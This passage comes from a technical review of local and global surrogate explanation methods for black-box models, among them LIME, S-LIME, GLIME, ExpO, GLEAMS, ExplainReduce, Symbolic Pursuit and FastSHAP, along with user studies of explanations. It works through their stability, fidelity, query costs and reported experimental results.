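Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. For the breast cancer case, the index averaged over all pairs of 20 runs was 0.59 for LIME's lists of five features and 0.85 for S-LIME's, with S-LIME using at most 10,000 samples. S-LIME's lists of up to four features were always identical.

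Some of the disagreement between runs is harmless because the features being confused have nearly equal effects. On a test function with known slopes, LIME's runs disagreed only about which feature ranked second and which ranked fourth. The candidates for second place had slopes of about 11 each, and those for fourth had slopes of 5.2 and 5.

The disagreement was much worse for a recurrent network that predicted sepsis from 24 hours of patient records. LIME treated each of 25 measurements at each hour as a separate feature, 600 in all. For two patients, its lists of five features had average indices of 0.26 and 0.18, so two runs typically shared about two features or fewer. S-LIME raised the averages to 1.0 and 0.78, using up to 100,000 samples. But Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit such a network, a problem that more samples cannot fix.

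LIME has an additional problem with images, which Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, traced to its weights. In their formulation, a sample with k patches removed has weight exp(−k/σ²). At a bandwidth of 0.25, removing one patch lowers the weight to about one ten-millionth, and removing 10 of 20 patches lowers it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only one random sample in 50,000 removes fewer than two of the 20 patches, so a typical run contains almost no information. The penalty that keeps coefficients small then dominates the fit and pushes them all towards zero.

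Tan and colleagues explained 100 ImageNet photographs with LIME, using ten random seeds for each. Even with more than 2,000 samples, two runs on the same photograph typically shared only 11 or 12 of their 20 most important patches, a Jaccard index of about 0.4. The surrogate also explained almost none of the variation in the model's outputs. LIME was more stable when they removed the weights or widened the bandwidth, which supports their diagnosis.

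One of their remedies draws samples close to the original image more often, so that no weights are needed. It gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. But at a bandwidth of 0.25, their formula removes any given patch only once in about nine million samples. Nearly all samples would be copies of the original image, and a penalised fit to identical copies gives every patch the same coefficient. Agreement between runs at that setting is therefore weak evidence of a good explanation. Their other main version avoids this problem by adding random noise to the image instead.

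More recent tests also indirectly separate noise from the shape of f. When *ExpProof* increased LIME's samples from 300 to 5,000, fidelity rose on every dataset, but its spread shrank substantially only on the German credit data. One would expect this if some of the spread comes from decision boundaries that are harder to fit in some places than in others.

The shape of f can also affect the noise. If f is exactly linear near an input, an unpenalised fit without bins recovers the same slopes from almost any set of samples. If f curves there, the slopes depend on which samples are drawn. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, found that repeated LIME explanations of fault detection agreed closely. For a neural network that predicted energy use, the explanations varied more for inputs near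 the boundary between building types.

Many definitions of stability combine both kinds of variation. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists small changes to the input and repeated runs under the same heading, and *ABLE* (2025) requires explanations to withstand both added noise and a new random seed. A low score on a combined measure does not show whether more samples would help. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) scores the two separately, using "stability" for repeated runs on the same input and "regularity" for similar inputs.

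High regularity is not always desirable. If a loan model treats applicants differently above and below an income threshold, accurate explanations on either side of it should differ. A very wide neighbourhood would hide the threshold and make the explanations more alike.

### Training the model to be easier to explain

Accurate explanations of neighbouring inputs can become more alike if f itself becomes straighter. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, developed ExpO, which changes how the black-box model is trained. At each training step, ExpO samples points around an input, fits a line to the model's current outputs there, and penalises the model for the line's error:

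training loss = prediction error + γ · error of the local linear fits

The constant γ sets how much straightness counts relative to accuracy. Ordinary penalties on the size of the network's weights had no comparable effect.

Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on several regression datasets and one dataset of hospital deaths. They measured how well an explanation matched the model at nearby points, and how much the explanation changed between an input and its neighbours. ExpO often improved these measures by more than 50%, and by about 25% in the weakest cases. Prediction error fell on three datasets and stayed similar on the other regression datasets.

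On the hospital data, ExpO reduced the average squared change in LIME's coefficients between neighbouring patients from 0.0255 to 0.0047 for one of the two outputs. Accuracy was 83.4% with ExpO and 83.0% without it. A version that needs less computation, because it varies one feature at a time, reduced the change to 0.0076 with an accuracy of 82.0%.

Making a model more linear around each input reduces its accuracy if γ is large enough. On a breast cancer dataset, a model with γ chosen for accuracy classified 99% of cases correctly, and LIME's local error was 0.10. A higher γ reduced that error to 0.0035, but accuracy fell to 92%. A moderate penalty may therefore leave accuracy unchanged, but a model that is almost linear around every input can make several times as many mistakes.

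These tests used only very close neighbours, with each feature randomly shifted by about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the results don't show how much further an explanation holds. ExpO also requires control over training, and it changes the model being explained. In one example from the Boston housing data, LIME's rounded coefficients were non-zero for all 11 features with the ordinary network, but for only seven with the ExpO network.

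### When a faithful surrogate misleads about the task

A surrogate can reproduce f closely and still predict f's target poorly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this with global linear surrogates fitted to the outputs of neural networks. He measured fidelity by R², the share of variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate accounts for, and also used R² to compare predictions with the true values.

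On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate's fidelity to the network was 0.92. The network predicted the true costs with an R² of 0.87, but the surrogate's R² was 0.67. An equally simple linear model, trained directly on the costs without using the network, predicted them better than the surrogate, with an R² of 0.78.

In a second experiment, Eshbaugh studied a shift in the data by training a network on California house prices from the middle 80% of the income range, then testing it on the lowest and highest 10%. The surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range, but 0.086 lower among high incomes. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups, so measuring fidelity alone would not have revealed that the network had lost its advantage over the surrogate.

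Fidelity fell to 0.29 for low incomes. Eshbaugh attributes this to strongly non-linear behaviour in that region. The way R² is calculated may also contribute. It compares a surrogate's error with the spread of the outputs, so it can be low simply because the network gives low-income areas similar prices. The surrogate's disadvantage for low incomes was 0.128, smaller than in the middle range.

The experiments don't test local surrogates, but the distinction between f and the task applies to them too. An explanation that follows f even where f is wrong is useful to someone looking for faults in the model. This is why LIME could reveal that the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting". But a high fidelity score is not evidence that "Posting" has something to do with atheism.

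## Experiments that replace many local fits with a few models or one formula

Explaining 10,000 loan decisions with LIME produces 10,000 linear models, many of them nearly identical. A bank could instead divide the input space in advance and fit one linear model to each part. It could also keep only a handful of the local models, or look for a single formula that approximates f everywhere.

### GLEAMS: a linear model in every box

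*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) builds a regional surrogate out of boxes. The user gives each feature a range, such as 0 to 120 for age, or takes the ranges from the training data. GLEAMS spreads N points evenly over these ranges with a Sobol sequence, which leaves fewer gaps than random sampling, and queries f at each point. It makes no further queries.

GLEAMS first fits one linear model to all the points. If the model's R² is above 0.95, the method stops. Otherwise it splits the space in two on one feature and repeats the procedure in each part. It also stops splitting a part that holds fewer than 2n_min points, where n_min is 20 or the number of features plus one, whichever is smaller.

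To choose a cut, GLEAMS sorts the points in a box by one feature and keeps running sums of the linear model's errors:

B(t) = (1/√n) · Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) · (1, xᵢ) / σ²

The sum covers the first fraction t of the n sorted points, yᵢ is the output of f, ŷᵢ is the linear model's prediction, and σ² is the average squared error. The intercept and each coefficient have their own running sum. If the linear model fits well, positive and negative errors cancel and the sums stay small. Where f bends, errors of the same sign follow one another and the sums grow. GLEAMS adds the absolute values of the sums, repeats this for every feature, and cuts at the highest peak.

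The result is a tree of boxes with known edges. To explain an input, GLEAMS finds its box and returns the coefficients and the range in which they apply, which LIME does not give. A user can also vary one feature and see how the prediction changes as the input moves from box to box. For a global summary, GLEAMS averages each coefficient's absolute value over all boxes, weighted by volume. For x² between 0 and 4, this average is 4, the mean slope over the range. However, weighting by volume means that boxes without any real inputs count as much as equally large boxes full of them.

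On x², the stopping rule also makes GLEAMS use more intervals than a good fit needs. On the range from 0 to 4, the first line has an R² of 0.94, just under the threshold, so GLEAMS cuts at about 3.15. The upper part then passes easily, but the lower part starts at zero, and on any interval that starts at zero the best line for x² has an R² of 15/16, or about 0.94, however short the interval is. GLEAMS therefore keeps cutting the lowest interval until it runs out of points. With 1,000 points it would produce about 25 intervals, roughly 19 of them below x = 1, where f is almost flat, although four lines are enough to cover the whole range with a tolerance of 0.125.

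If the range started at 1 instead, the first line would have an R² of 0.98 and GLEAMS would stop there, even though the line is wrong by up to 1.5. Because R² measures error relative to the spread of outputs, the same threshold permits large errors where f is steep and only very small ones where it is flat. A limit on the absolute error would avoid both problems.

### Good results on wine, poor ones with more features

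Visani and colleagues compared GLEAMS with LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots, which show f's average output at each value of a feature. They used data on wine quality, house sales and the progression of Parkinson's disease. For each dataset they trained boosted decision trees and a neural network with two layers of 264 neurons.

Their main measure is local monotonicity. Starting from the explained input, they move one feature at a time across its range inside the GLEAMS box and record the average squared change in the output. They then rank the features by this change and, separately, by the absolute size of their attributions. The score is the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

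| Dataset and black-box model | LIME | SHAP | Partial dependence | GLEAMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, boosted trees | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Wine, neural network | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| House sales, boosted trees | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| House sales, neural network | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.83 | −0.19 |
| Parkinson's, boosted trees | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Parkinson's, neural network | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

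GLEAMS scored higher than LIME for the boosted trees on all three datasets and for the neural network on the wine dataset. For the other two networks, it ranked features at or slightly below chance level. The measure favours GLEAMS because it records changes inside boxes that GLEAMS defined, so the failures are stronger evidence than the successes. Units may also affect the results, since a house price changes far more per bedroom than per square foot, and a ranking by raw slopes can therefore differ from a ranking by actual influence.

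Visani and colleagues attribute the failures to the larger number of features and the networks' rougher surfaces. They expect more points to help but did not test this. They give the number of Sobol points as 15, which is probably an exponent, because Sobol sequences usually have a power of two as their length and 15 points would be too few for Wine. Wine has 11 features, so a box needs at least 24 points before GLEAMS cuts it. If the number was 2¹⁵, or 32,768, GLEAMS used about as many queries per model as LIME uses for seven explanations.

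Even 32,768 points are too few to divide the space finely. Cutting each of 11 features once produces 2,048 boxes with 16 points apiece. With 20 features, one cut each would produce more than a million boxes, 32 times the number of points, so most features can never be cut in most parts of the space. Small boxes also make R² unreliable, because a linear model of 11 features has 12 coefficients and can fit 12 points perfectly whatever f does between them. The R² in a box of 16 points is therefore high but gives almost no information about the fit on other inputs.

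In another test, each black box could use only some of the features (six for wine, ten for the other datasets), and the explanation had to identify them. On average, GLEAMS found between 50% and 77% of them, LIME between 74% and 89%, and SHAP between 69% and 100%. Visani and colleagues consider GLEAMS comparable to LIME, though slightly worse. That description fits the wine results, but for the boosted trees on the Parkinson's data, GLEAMS found 50% of the features and LIME found 86%.

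GLEAMS works best when f consists of linear pieces with box-shaped boundaries. It recovered the pieces of two such artificial functions almost perfectly. The pieces of a ReLU network usually have slanted boundaries, which boxes can approximate only in small steps. GLEAMS also assumes that all features are continuous, so it does not yet handle categorical features such as job type.

### ExplainReduce: keeping a few of the local models

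A bank that already has hundreds of local explanations may not need to divide the space. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, noticed that neighbouring inputs often have interchangeable local models, so most of the models are redundant. Their method selects a small set of local models from a large one.

ExplainReduce starts with m local models g₁ to g_m, which may come from LIME, SHAP, smoothed gradients or any other method whose explanations can make predictions. It applies every model to every one of the n inputs in the data, including inputs far from the one for which the model was made, and records the loss ℓ, a measure of disagreement with f. The coverage of a selected set S is

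C(S, ε) = (1/n) · |{ j : min over i in S of ℓ(gᵢ(xⱼ), f(xⱼ)) ≤ ε }|

An input counts as covered if at least one selected model comes within the tolerance ε. By default, Seppäläinen and colleagues set ε at the 30th percentile of the black box's errors on the training data.

Finding the best k models out of 500 by trying every combination would take too long. ExplainReduce instead uses a greedy search, which first takes the model that covers the most inputs, then the one that adds the most uncovered inputs, and so on until it has k. A classic theorem guarantees that this reaches at least

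1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ

of the best possible coverage. For five models that is 67%, and it never falls below 63%.

The greedy search can miss the best set of lines even on x². Suppose the range is 0 to 4, the tolerance is 0.125, and the candidates are the best lines for windows of width 1 centred at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 3.5. Each line covers a quarter of the range, so they are tied at first. If the search starts with the line centred at 2, it leaves a gap of width 1.5 on either side. The next two lines each cover two thirds of one gap, and the fourth can fill only one of the two remainders. The four lines then cover 87.5% of the range, although the lines centred at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 would cover all of it.

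The method can also minimise average loss instead of maximising coverage, or weight both equally. The last option, which Seppäläinen and colleagues call Balanced, did best overall in their experiments.

### How few models were enough

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested the method on twelve datasets, six for regression and six for classification. The data included air quality, car prices, gas turbine emissions, small molecules, spam and particle collisions. The black boxes were neural networks, random forests, boosted models and a support vector machine. On most datasets, about five models matched f on new inputs as well as the full set of local explanations did, and sometimes better. Adding more models reduced the loss very little. They plot loss against the number of models but do not state the minimum number each dataset needs, so "about five" is a general pattern and some datasets may need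 more.

A set of five local models can do better on new inputs than the 500 it was selected from, because the test assigns each new input the explanation of the nearest training input. With the full set, that explanation may have been fitted to a single point and its noise. Each selected model has already worked for many inputs, so it is more likely to work for a new one.

A smaller test with 100 LIME explanations on four datasets gives exact coverage figures. Five greedily chosen models covered 78% to 86% of the inputs on average, and the best possible five covered 80% to 87%, so the greedy search loses very little coverage in practice. But even the best five left at least an eighth of the inputs outside the tolerance.

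In one case study, ExplainReduce cut 500 local explanations of a random forest to four. The forest classified particle jets as coming from quarks or gluons. The four models agreed with physical theory, for example by treating wide jets as more typical of gluons, and resembled the averages the same group had earlier obtained by clustering explanations. In another case study, the data came from four clusters, each with its own linear rule plus noise, and the four selected models had coefficients close to those of the true rules. This was the most favourable case possible for the method, because four linear models were the correct answer.

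Seppäläinen and colleagues also compared ExplainReduce with LIME's own procedure for picking a varied selection, a method that merges decision rules, and an integer-programming method. ExplainReduce matched or beat all three in nearly every case, though the rule-merging method did slightly better on telescope data. ExplainReduce took seconds, while the rule-merging and integer-programming methods took hundreds or thousands of seconds.

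### What coverage leaves out

An input counts as covered if the model gives the right output there, even if the model's slope is wrong. For example, the tangent to x³ at x = 1 is 3x − 2. At x = −2, both the line and x³ equal −8, so the line covers that input. But the slope of x³ there is 12, while the line's slope is 3, so a reader who used the line to explain the effect of a small change at −2 would underestimate it by about a factor of four.

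Such coincidences become more common with more features. For the sum of five squared features used earlier, a linear fit on a cube of half-width 1.55 around the centre has the correct slopes at the centre. It matches f to within 0.125 on a thin shell at distance 2 from the centre. This shell holds about 2.6% of the input space, 160 times the volume of the largest convex region in which any single linear model could meet the same tolerance. On most of the shell, however, the slopes are wrong. The finding that five models are enough is therefore about outputs. Measuring how well the selected models reproduce f's response to small changes would need a separate experiment, although one of the paper's measures partly tests this. It applies each model to the five nearest neighbours of its input, and small sets did about as well as full ones on this measure.

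The reader also has to know which of the five models applies. On the training data, ExplainReduce assigns each input to the model with the lowest loss, which requires the output of f. For a new input, it uses the model assigned to the nearest training input, which Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge has obvious limitations. The selection does not depend on where inputs lie, so inputs that share a model may be scattered across the input space, with no rule to describe them.

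In an experiment on the Adult dataset, a neural network predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000. A single linear model for all inputs had a lower loss on new inputs than the full sets of LIME-style local models, although it covered only about 60% of inputs within the tolerance. The local sets did better on the training data, where each input could have the model that suited it best. The sets contained good explanations, but the nearest-neighbour rule did not reliably select them for new inputs.

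### Symbolic Pursuit: a formula for the whole input space

A single formula that holds everywhere removes the need to assign inputs to models. Alaa and van der Schaar introduced an early version, the symbolic metamodel, in 2019. It is the sum of one curve for each feature and one for the product of each pair of features. With d features, that makes d(d + 1)/2 curves, or 55 for ten features and 210 for 20, so the formula is too long for most people to read.

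Symbolic Pursuit, the method that Crabbe and colleagues motivated with the Cox model, needs far fewer terms. It first scales every feature to lie between 0 and 1. The formula is then

f̂(x) = w₁g₁(s₁) + … + w_K g_K(s_K)

s_k = max(0, v_k · x / (‖v_k‖√d))

Each s_k is a weighted sum of the features, with weights v_k, rescaled to stay between 0 and 1. Each g_k is a function of one variable, and w_k is the term's weight. The method fits the first term to f and each later term to what the earlier ones leave unexplained. After adding a term, it readjusts the earlier ones, and it stops once the remaining error is small enough.

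A term can combine features before applying a nonlinear function, so very few terms can represent some functions that need many linear pieces. The function (x₁ + … + x₅)² needs one term. The product xz needs three, since it equals ½[(x + z)² − x² − z²]. The Cox model needs one if all its coefficients are positive. A sum of five squares needs five, while a set of linear models would need more than 6,200 convex regions for a tolerance of 0.125.

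The curves are Meijer G-functions, a family that includes exponentials, logarithms, sines, polynomials and many less familiar functions. Four whole numbers determine the general type of curve, and gradient descent can adjust the other parameters because they vary continuously. Crabbe and colleagues prove that five choices of the four whole numbers cover most familiar functions. Their algorithm tries all five for each term and keeps the best. A symbolic metamodel instead fits all its terms at once, so trying every combination for ten features would take 5⁵⁵ runs.

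### How closely the formula follows the black box

Crabbe and colleagues fitted formulas to a neural network and a support vector machine on five small datasets, with five random splits of each dataset. The R² in this table compares the formula's outputs with those of the black box on test data.

| Dataset | R², neural network | Terms | R², support vector machine | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.964 | 1–2 | 0.904 | 1–2 |
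| Yacht resistance | 0.978 | 1–2 | 0.973 | 1–3 |
| Boston house prices | 0.952 | 1–3 | 0.984 | 1–3 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.988 | 1–2 | 0.985 | 2–3 |
| Concrete strength | 0.988 | 1–3 | 0.971 | 1–5 |

Of the 50 formulas, 15 had a single term and 48 had at most three. The formulas predicted the true values about as well as the black boxes did, with small losses in most cases. The largest loss was for the support vector machine on concrete, where R² against the true values fell from 0.68 to 0.62.

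These results are good, but the black boxes were easy to approximate. Both used the default settings of a standard software library. The network's R² was only 0.18 against true wine quality and 0.43 on the yacht data. A formula with one term is a single weighted sum passed through one curve, so any black box it matches closely must have a simple shape. None of the datasets has more than 13 features. The experiments therefore don't show how many terms a formula would need to match a large, accurate network, and it could need a great many if the network has learned many unrelated interactions.

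### Reading the wine formula

For one of the wine networks, the formula had two terms. Crabbe and colleagues expanded it around a single wine, which gives a first-order explanation:

f̂(x) ≈ 1.001 − 0.234s₁ + 0.328s₂

Writing out s₁ and s₂ gives one coefficient per feature. The largest were for pH, sulphates and alcohol, which LIME also ranked highest for this wine. LIME included free and total sulphur dioxide as well, but their coefficients in the formula were small. Changing the sulphur dioxide values and querying the network would show which explanation was right.

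The formula also gives second-order terms, which LIME does not. For this wine they are 0.0623s₁² − 0.0002s₂², so nearly all the curvature comes from the first term. Squaring a weighted sum produces a product for every pair of features, whose size depends on both features' weights. In this formula, fixed acidity interacts substantially with density, sulphates and alcohol but almost not at all with pH, although pH matters a good deal by itself.

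Two numbers and two lists of weights replace the 66 second-order terms in a full second-order explanation of 11 features. The formula is this short because it restricts which interactions it can express. If fixed acidity interacts with both alcohol and density through a single curved term, then alcohol and density must also interact with each other, but the network need not follow this pattern. A high R² does not show that it does, because two functions can have nearly equal outputs and quite different curvature. The interaction of fixed acidity and alcohol is easy to check with four queries, as with xz.

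The wine formula is also hard to read, because neither g₁ nor g₂ is a function with a familiar name. Each is defined by an integral in the complex plane, from which most readers learn nothing. Crabbe and colleagues reply that anyone can still expand the formula around an input, as they did. This works, but the result is again a local explanation, though one that requires no further queries and includes interactions. Plotting g₁ and g₂ seems a better remedy, since each depends on one number and can be shown whole in a small graph. Crabbe and colleagues also suggest a penalty during fitting that favours simpler functions.

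The formula is continuous, so it suits networks better than decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps. For a classifier, it has to describe the probability of a class instead of the final decision.

### The test against LIME and SHAP

Crabbe and colleagues also compared Symbolic Pursuit directly with LIME and SHAP, and it appears to be far more accurate. The black box was a linear function of three features, f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃, with random positive slopes. Each method explained 30 random inputs. The researchers rescaled each explanation and the vector of slopes to length 1, then compared the two. Over 100 repetitions, the mean squared error was 0.02 for Symbolic Pursuit and 0.66 for both LIME and SHAP.

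Even for a linear function, however, SHAP values differ from the slopes because they also depend on how far each feature is from its mean. The features ranged evenly from 0 to 1, so even an exact SHAP value is negative for any feature below 0.5, although every slope is positive.

The reported mean squared error of 0.66 is almost exactly what perfect SHAP values would score. If the slopes β and the SHAP values φ both have length 1, their squared distance is 2 − 2β·φ. Every input has a mirror image on the other side of the mean, where all the attributions have the opposite sign, so β·φ averages zero and the squared distance averages 2. Dividing by three, the number of coefficients, gives a mean squared error of 0.67.

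The same calculation probably explains LIME's result. With the default bins and evenly spread data, LIME's coefficients also change sign on the other side of the mean. LIME without bins would have returned the slopes of a linear function almost exactly. The test shows that Symbolic Pursuit can recover a linear function, but it gives no evidence that LIME or SHAP made mistakes, because it scored them on a quantity that neither method was computing.

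### Groups, forests and trained explainers

Other methods share some of the work between inputs without producing one surrogate for the whole space. MAPLE (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) treats two inputs as close if they often land in the same leaf of a random forest's trees. To explain an input, it fits a linear model to existing data, weighted by closeness to that input. It can explain a black box using only f's outputs on that data, so further explanations need few new queries, but each input still needs its own fit.

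A group-level explanation describes a set of similar inputs. The average slope of x² between −4 and 4 is zero, which suggests that x has no effect. Splitting the inputs at zero gives one group with an average slope of −4 and another with an average slope of 4. Recent work forms such groups by clustering inputs on both their features and their explanations. The group averages are easier to read than thousands of separate explanations, but they hide the variation within each group, where the slope of x² still varies by 8.

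VINE, which Britton published in 2019, groups whole curves instead of slopes. It varies one feature of each input, records how f responds, and clusters curves with similar shapes. It then looks for a simple rule that describes each cluster. If f is xz and z is spread evenly around zero, MASALA's plots may miss the effect of x, but VINE can separate the rising curves from the falling ones and describe the two groups by the sign of z. With 1,000 inputs, 20 features and 20 values per feature, recording the curves takes 400,000 queries. VINE displays one feature at a time, so the reader has 20 sets of curves to study.

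A formula can also serve as a local surrogate. SLIME, part of the SymTorch software (2026), uses symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fits the data, whereas LIME fits a linear model. The formula can capture curvature around an input, but it may fail in the next region.

FastSHAP (Jethani et al., 2021) avoids refitting by training a second neural network that takes an input and returns its attributions in one pass. During training, the method hides random subsets of features, records how the black box's output changes, and penalises the second network when its attributions do not add up to that change. Training takes many queries, but explaining 10,000 inputs afterwards takes seconds.

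Each FastSHAP explanation still applies to only one input, so one applicant's attributions can't tell us what another's would be. The second network contains the function that maps inputs to attributions, but that network is as hard to read as the first. The attributions are also estimates of Shapley values, and even exact Shapley values could not show how f responds to a small change, for the reasons Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

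### Queries, regions and readability

The methods differ in when they query f, where their explanations apply and what the reader has to study as the number of features d grows.

| Method | Queries of f | Where an explanation applies | What the reader studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | A new set for every input | Near the input, with no stated edge | A few coefficients per input |
| GLEAMS | One set, probably 32,768 in the tests | A box with known edges | d coefficients per box, and more boxes as d grows |
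| ExplainReduce | Those of the initial explanations | Inputs assigned to the same model | About five models in most tests, with up to d coefficients each |
| Symbolic metamodel | One set | The whole input space | d(d + 1)/2 curves |
| Symbolic Pursuit | One set | The whole input space | One to five curves in the tests, with d weights each |
| FastSHAP | Many during training | One input | d attributions per input |

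LIME needs the fewest queries for a single explanation, at 5,000. After about seven explanations, GLEAMS needs fewer in total. ExplainReduce starts from 500 local explanations by default. If these came from LIME, they would take 2.5 million queries, and ExplainReduce would save queries over LIME only after 500 inputs. The number of queries can be far lower with other local methods, because some, such as the one used in the particle-jet study, need only f's outputs on existing data.

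Fidelity is harder to compare, since no experiment tested GLEAMS, ExplainReduce and Symbolic Pursuit on the same black boxes with the same measure. The shape of f probably matters more than the choice of method. If a loan model is linear in income except for a jump at $30,000, GLEAMS can describe it with two boxes once its cut lands on the jump. A continuous formula has to replace the jump with a steep slope, and will be wrong for applicants with incomes very close to $30,000. If the model instead multiplies risk by a constant factor for every extra $1,000 of debt, a formula can express that in one term, while GLEAMS has to keep adding boxes to become more accurate.

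## What people infer from local explanations

Someone who has seen only the slope of x² at x = 1 may assume that the slope is the same at x = 3. To find out whether people make such mistakes, researchers show them explanations and then ask them to predict the model's output. They ask about new inputs to test whether people apply an explanation outside its region, and about altered versions of an explained input to test whether people understand how the output responds to a change.

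### Rules compared with weights

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a test of the first kind when they introduced Anchors. They recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students worked with two models, one that classified people by income and one that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested. Each student saw LIME explanations for one model and Anchors rules for the other. For each model, the students looked at ten outputs without explanations and then predicted the output for ten new inputs. They predicted ten more outputs after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second. In a further task, they predicted a model's answers to 20 questions about an image.

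The students had to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. In the table, the first figure is precision, the share of their predictions that were correct. The figure in brackets is perceived coverage, the share of inputs for which they made a prediction.

| Task | No explanation | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 54.8% (79.6%) | 68.3% (89.2%) | 100.0% (43.1%) |
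| Income, two explanations | as above | 89.9% (78.5%) | 87.4% (62.3%) |
| Rearrest, one explanation | 83.1% (63.5%) | 98.1% (55.4%) | 97.8% (24.6%) |
| Rearrest, two explanations | as above | 72.9% (63.1%) | 95.8% (45.4%) |
| First image | 61.5% (39.8%) | 57.5% (71.5%) | 93.0% (31.9%) |
| Second image | 68.4% (30.8%) | 76.3% (54.2%) | 98.9% (27.3%) |

On the first image, students with LIME answered almost twice as often as they had without an explanation, but were no more accurate. They seem to have applied the explanation to questions it did not fit. Students with rules answered less often and were usually right. They took 4 to 19 seconds per prediction, compared with 9 to 38 seconds for students with LIME.

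Multiplying the two figures gives a different ranking. After one explanation of the income model, students given a LIME explanation predicted about 61% of all inputs correctly and 28% wrongly, while those given a rule predicted 43% correctly and none wrongly. LIME led to more correct predictions in total in all six comparisons, but also to many more wrong ones in four. Rules are therefore better for a reader who would much rather have no answer than a wrong one.

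The 26 students were split between two methods, so each figure for LIME or Anchors comes from about 13 people. Ribeiro and colleagues marked the statistically significant differences but gave no confidence intervals for precision or coverage. Some results also look erratic, such as the fall in precision with LIME on the rearrest task, from 98% to 73% after a second explanation. Many students said it was hard to combine the weights of several explanations, which may explain part of the fall.

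### How many inputs a rule leaves uncovered

A rule may help because it states where it applies. A reader of the rule about "not" and "bad" can check a new sentence for both words, but a reader of a LIME explanation has to guess whether the new sentence is close enough to the explained one. Readers would naturally apply the explanation wherever the features it names have the same values, but *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) warns that a linear explanation can be wrong there even when it is accurate on average over its neighbourhood.

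Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated readers, using three datasets and three types of model. A reader who applied every LIME explanation to every input was right 66% to 81% of the time, compared with 93% to nearly 100% for a reader who used rules only where they applied. A third reader used a LIME explanation only when it gave a probability above a threshold, which the researchers set so that this reader was as precise as the one with rules. On average, one LIME explanation then covered 2% to 22% of inputs and one rule covered 1% to 29%, and neither was consistently ahead.

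Linear weights can therefore be as precise as rules over a similar share of inputs, if the reader knows which inputs the weights apply to. A real reader would not know this, because the right threshold for applying them varied from 67% to 91% and the researchers needed the test data to find it. This suggests that LIME's lower precision in the simulation came largely from not specifying where its weights apply, rather than from its linear form.

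Stating a rule's scope also shows how few inputs the rule covers. On average, the broadest rules, for a logistic regression on loan data, covered 28.6% of inputs, and the narrowest, for a neural network on the rearrest data, covered just over 1%. For boosted trees on the rearrest data, the average rule covered 4.8% of inputs, but ten rules chosen to cover as many inputs as possible together covered about half.

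Narrow rules are most likely near a decision boundary. The income model gave one person a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000. The rule for that person had nine conditions, including age, race, occupation and marital status, so hardly anyone else would meet them all. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a LIME explanation may be more useful here, although readers might still apply it too widely. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) adds theoretical support to Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's claim that accurate local explanations typically need extremely small regions.

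After seeing one rule, the students made predictions for 43% of inputs on the income task (their perceived coverage), whereas the average rule in the simulation covered 8% to 11%. Either the study used unusually broad rules or the students also relied on the examples they had browsed, in which case the rules don't fully account for the students' precision.

Rules share LIME's problem with continuous features. The Alan Turing Institute points out that Anchors has to discretise them, which can create arbitrary thresholds. For example, the nine-condition rule applies to people aged 29 to 37 and does not show what would happen at 38.

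### When people have to answer every time

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, criticised the Anchors study for letting students do well by guessing the true answer, since an accurate model usually gives it too. They also objected that students could skip any input that a rule did not cover, which favours very specific rules. In their own study, they therefore required an answer for every input and chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them.

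The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some were tested twice, and together they made 2,166 predictions about two models, one that classified movie reviews as positive or negative and one that classified people by income. In the test with new inputs, participants studied 16 examples and predicted the model's outputs for other inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the test with altered inputs, they saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

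The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Average accuracy without explanations was between 63% and 71%. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both datasets.

| Explanation | Income data | Movie reviews | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
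| Anchors | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Similar example | 1.7 ± 10.1 | 3.7 ± 9.7 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Path to the other class | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| All four combined | 0.3 ± 10.3 | 3.8 ± 11.1 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 results are statistically significant: LIME on the income data, and similar examples for altered inputs. If no explanation had any effect, we would still expect about one significant result by chance. The intervals are also wide, so a study of this size could have missed useful effects. No group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the improvement might come from studying the examples a second time.

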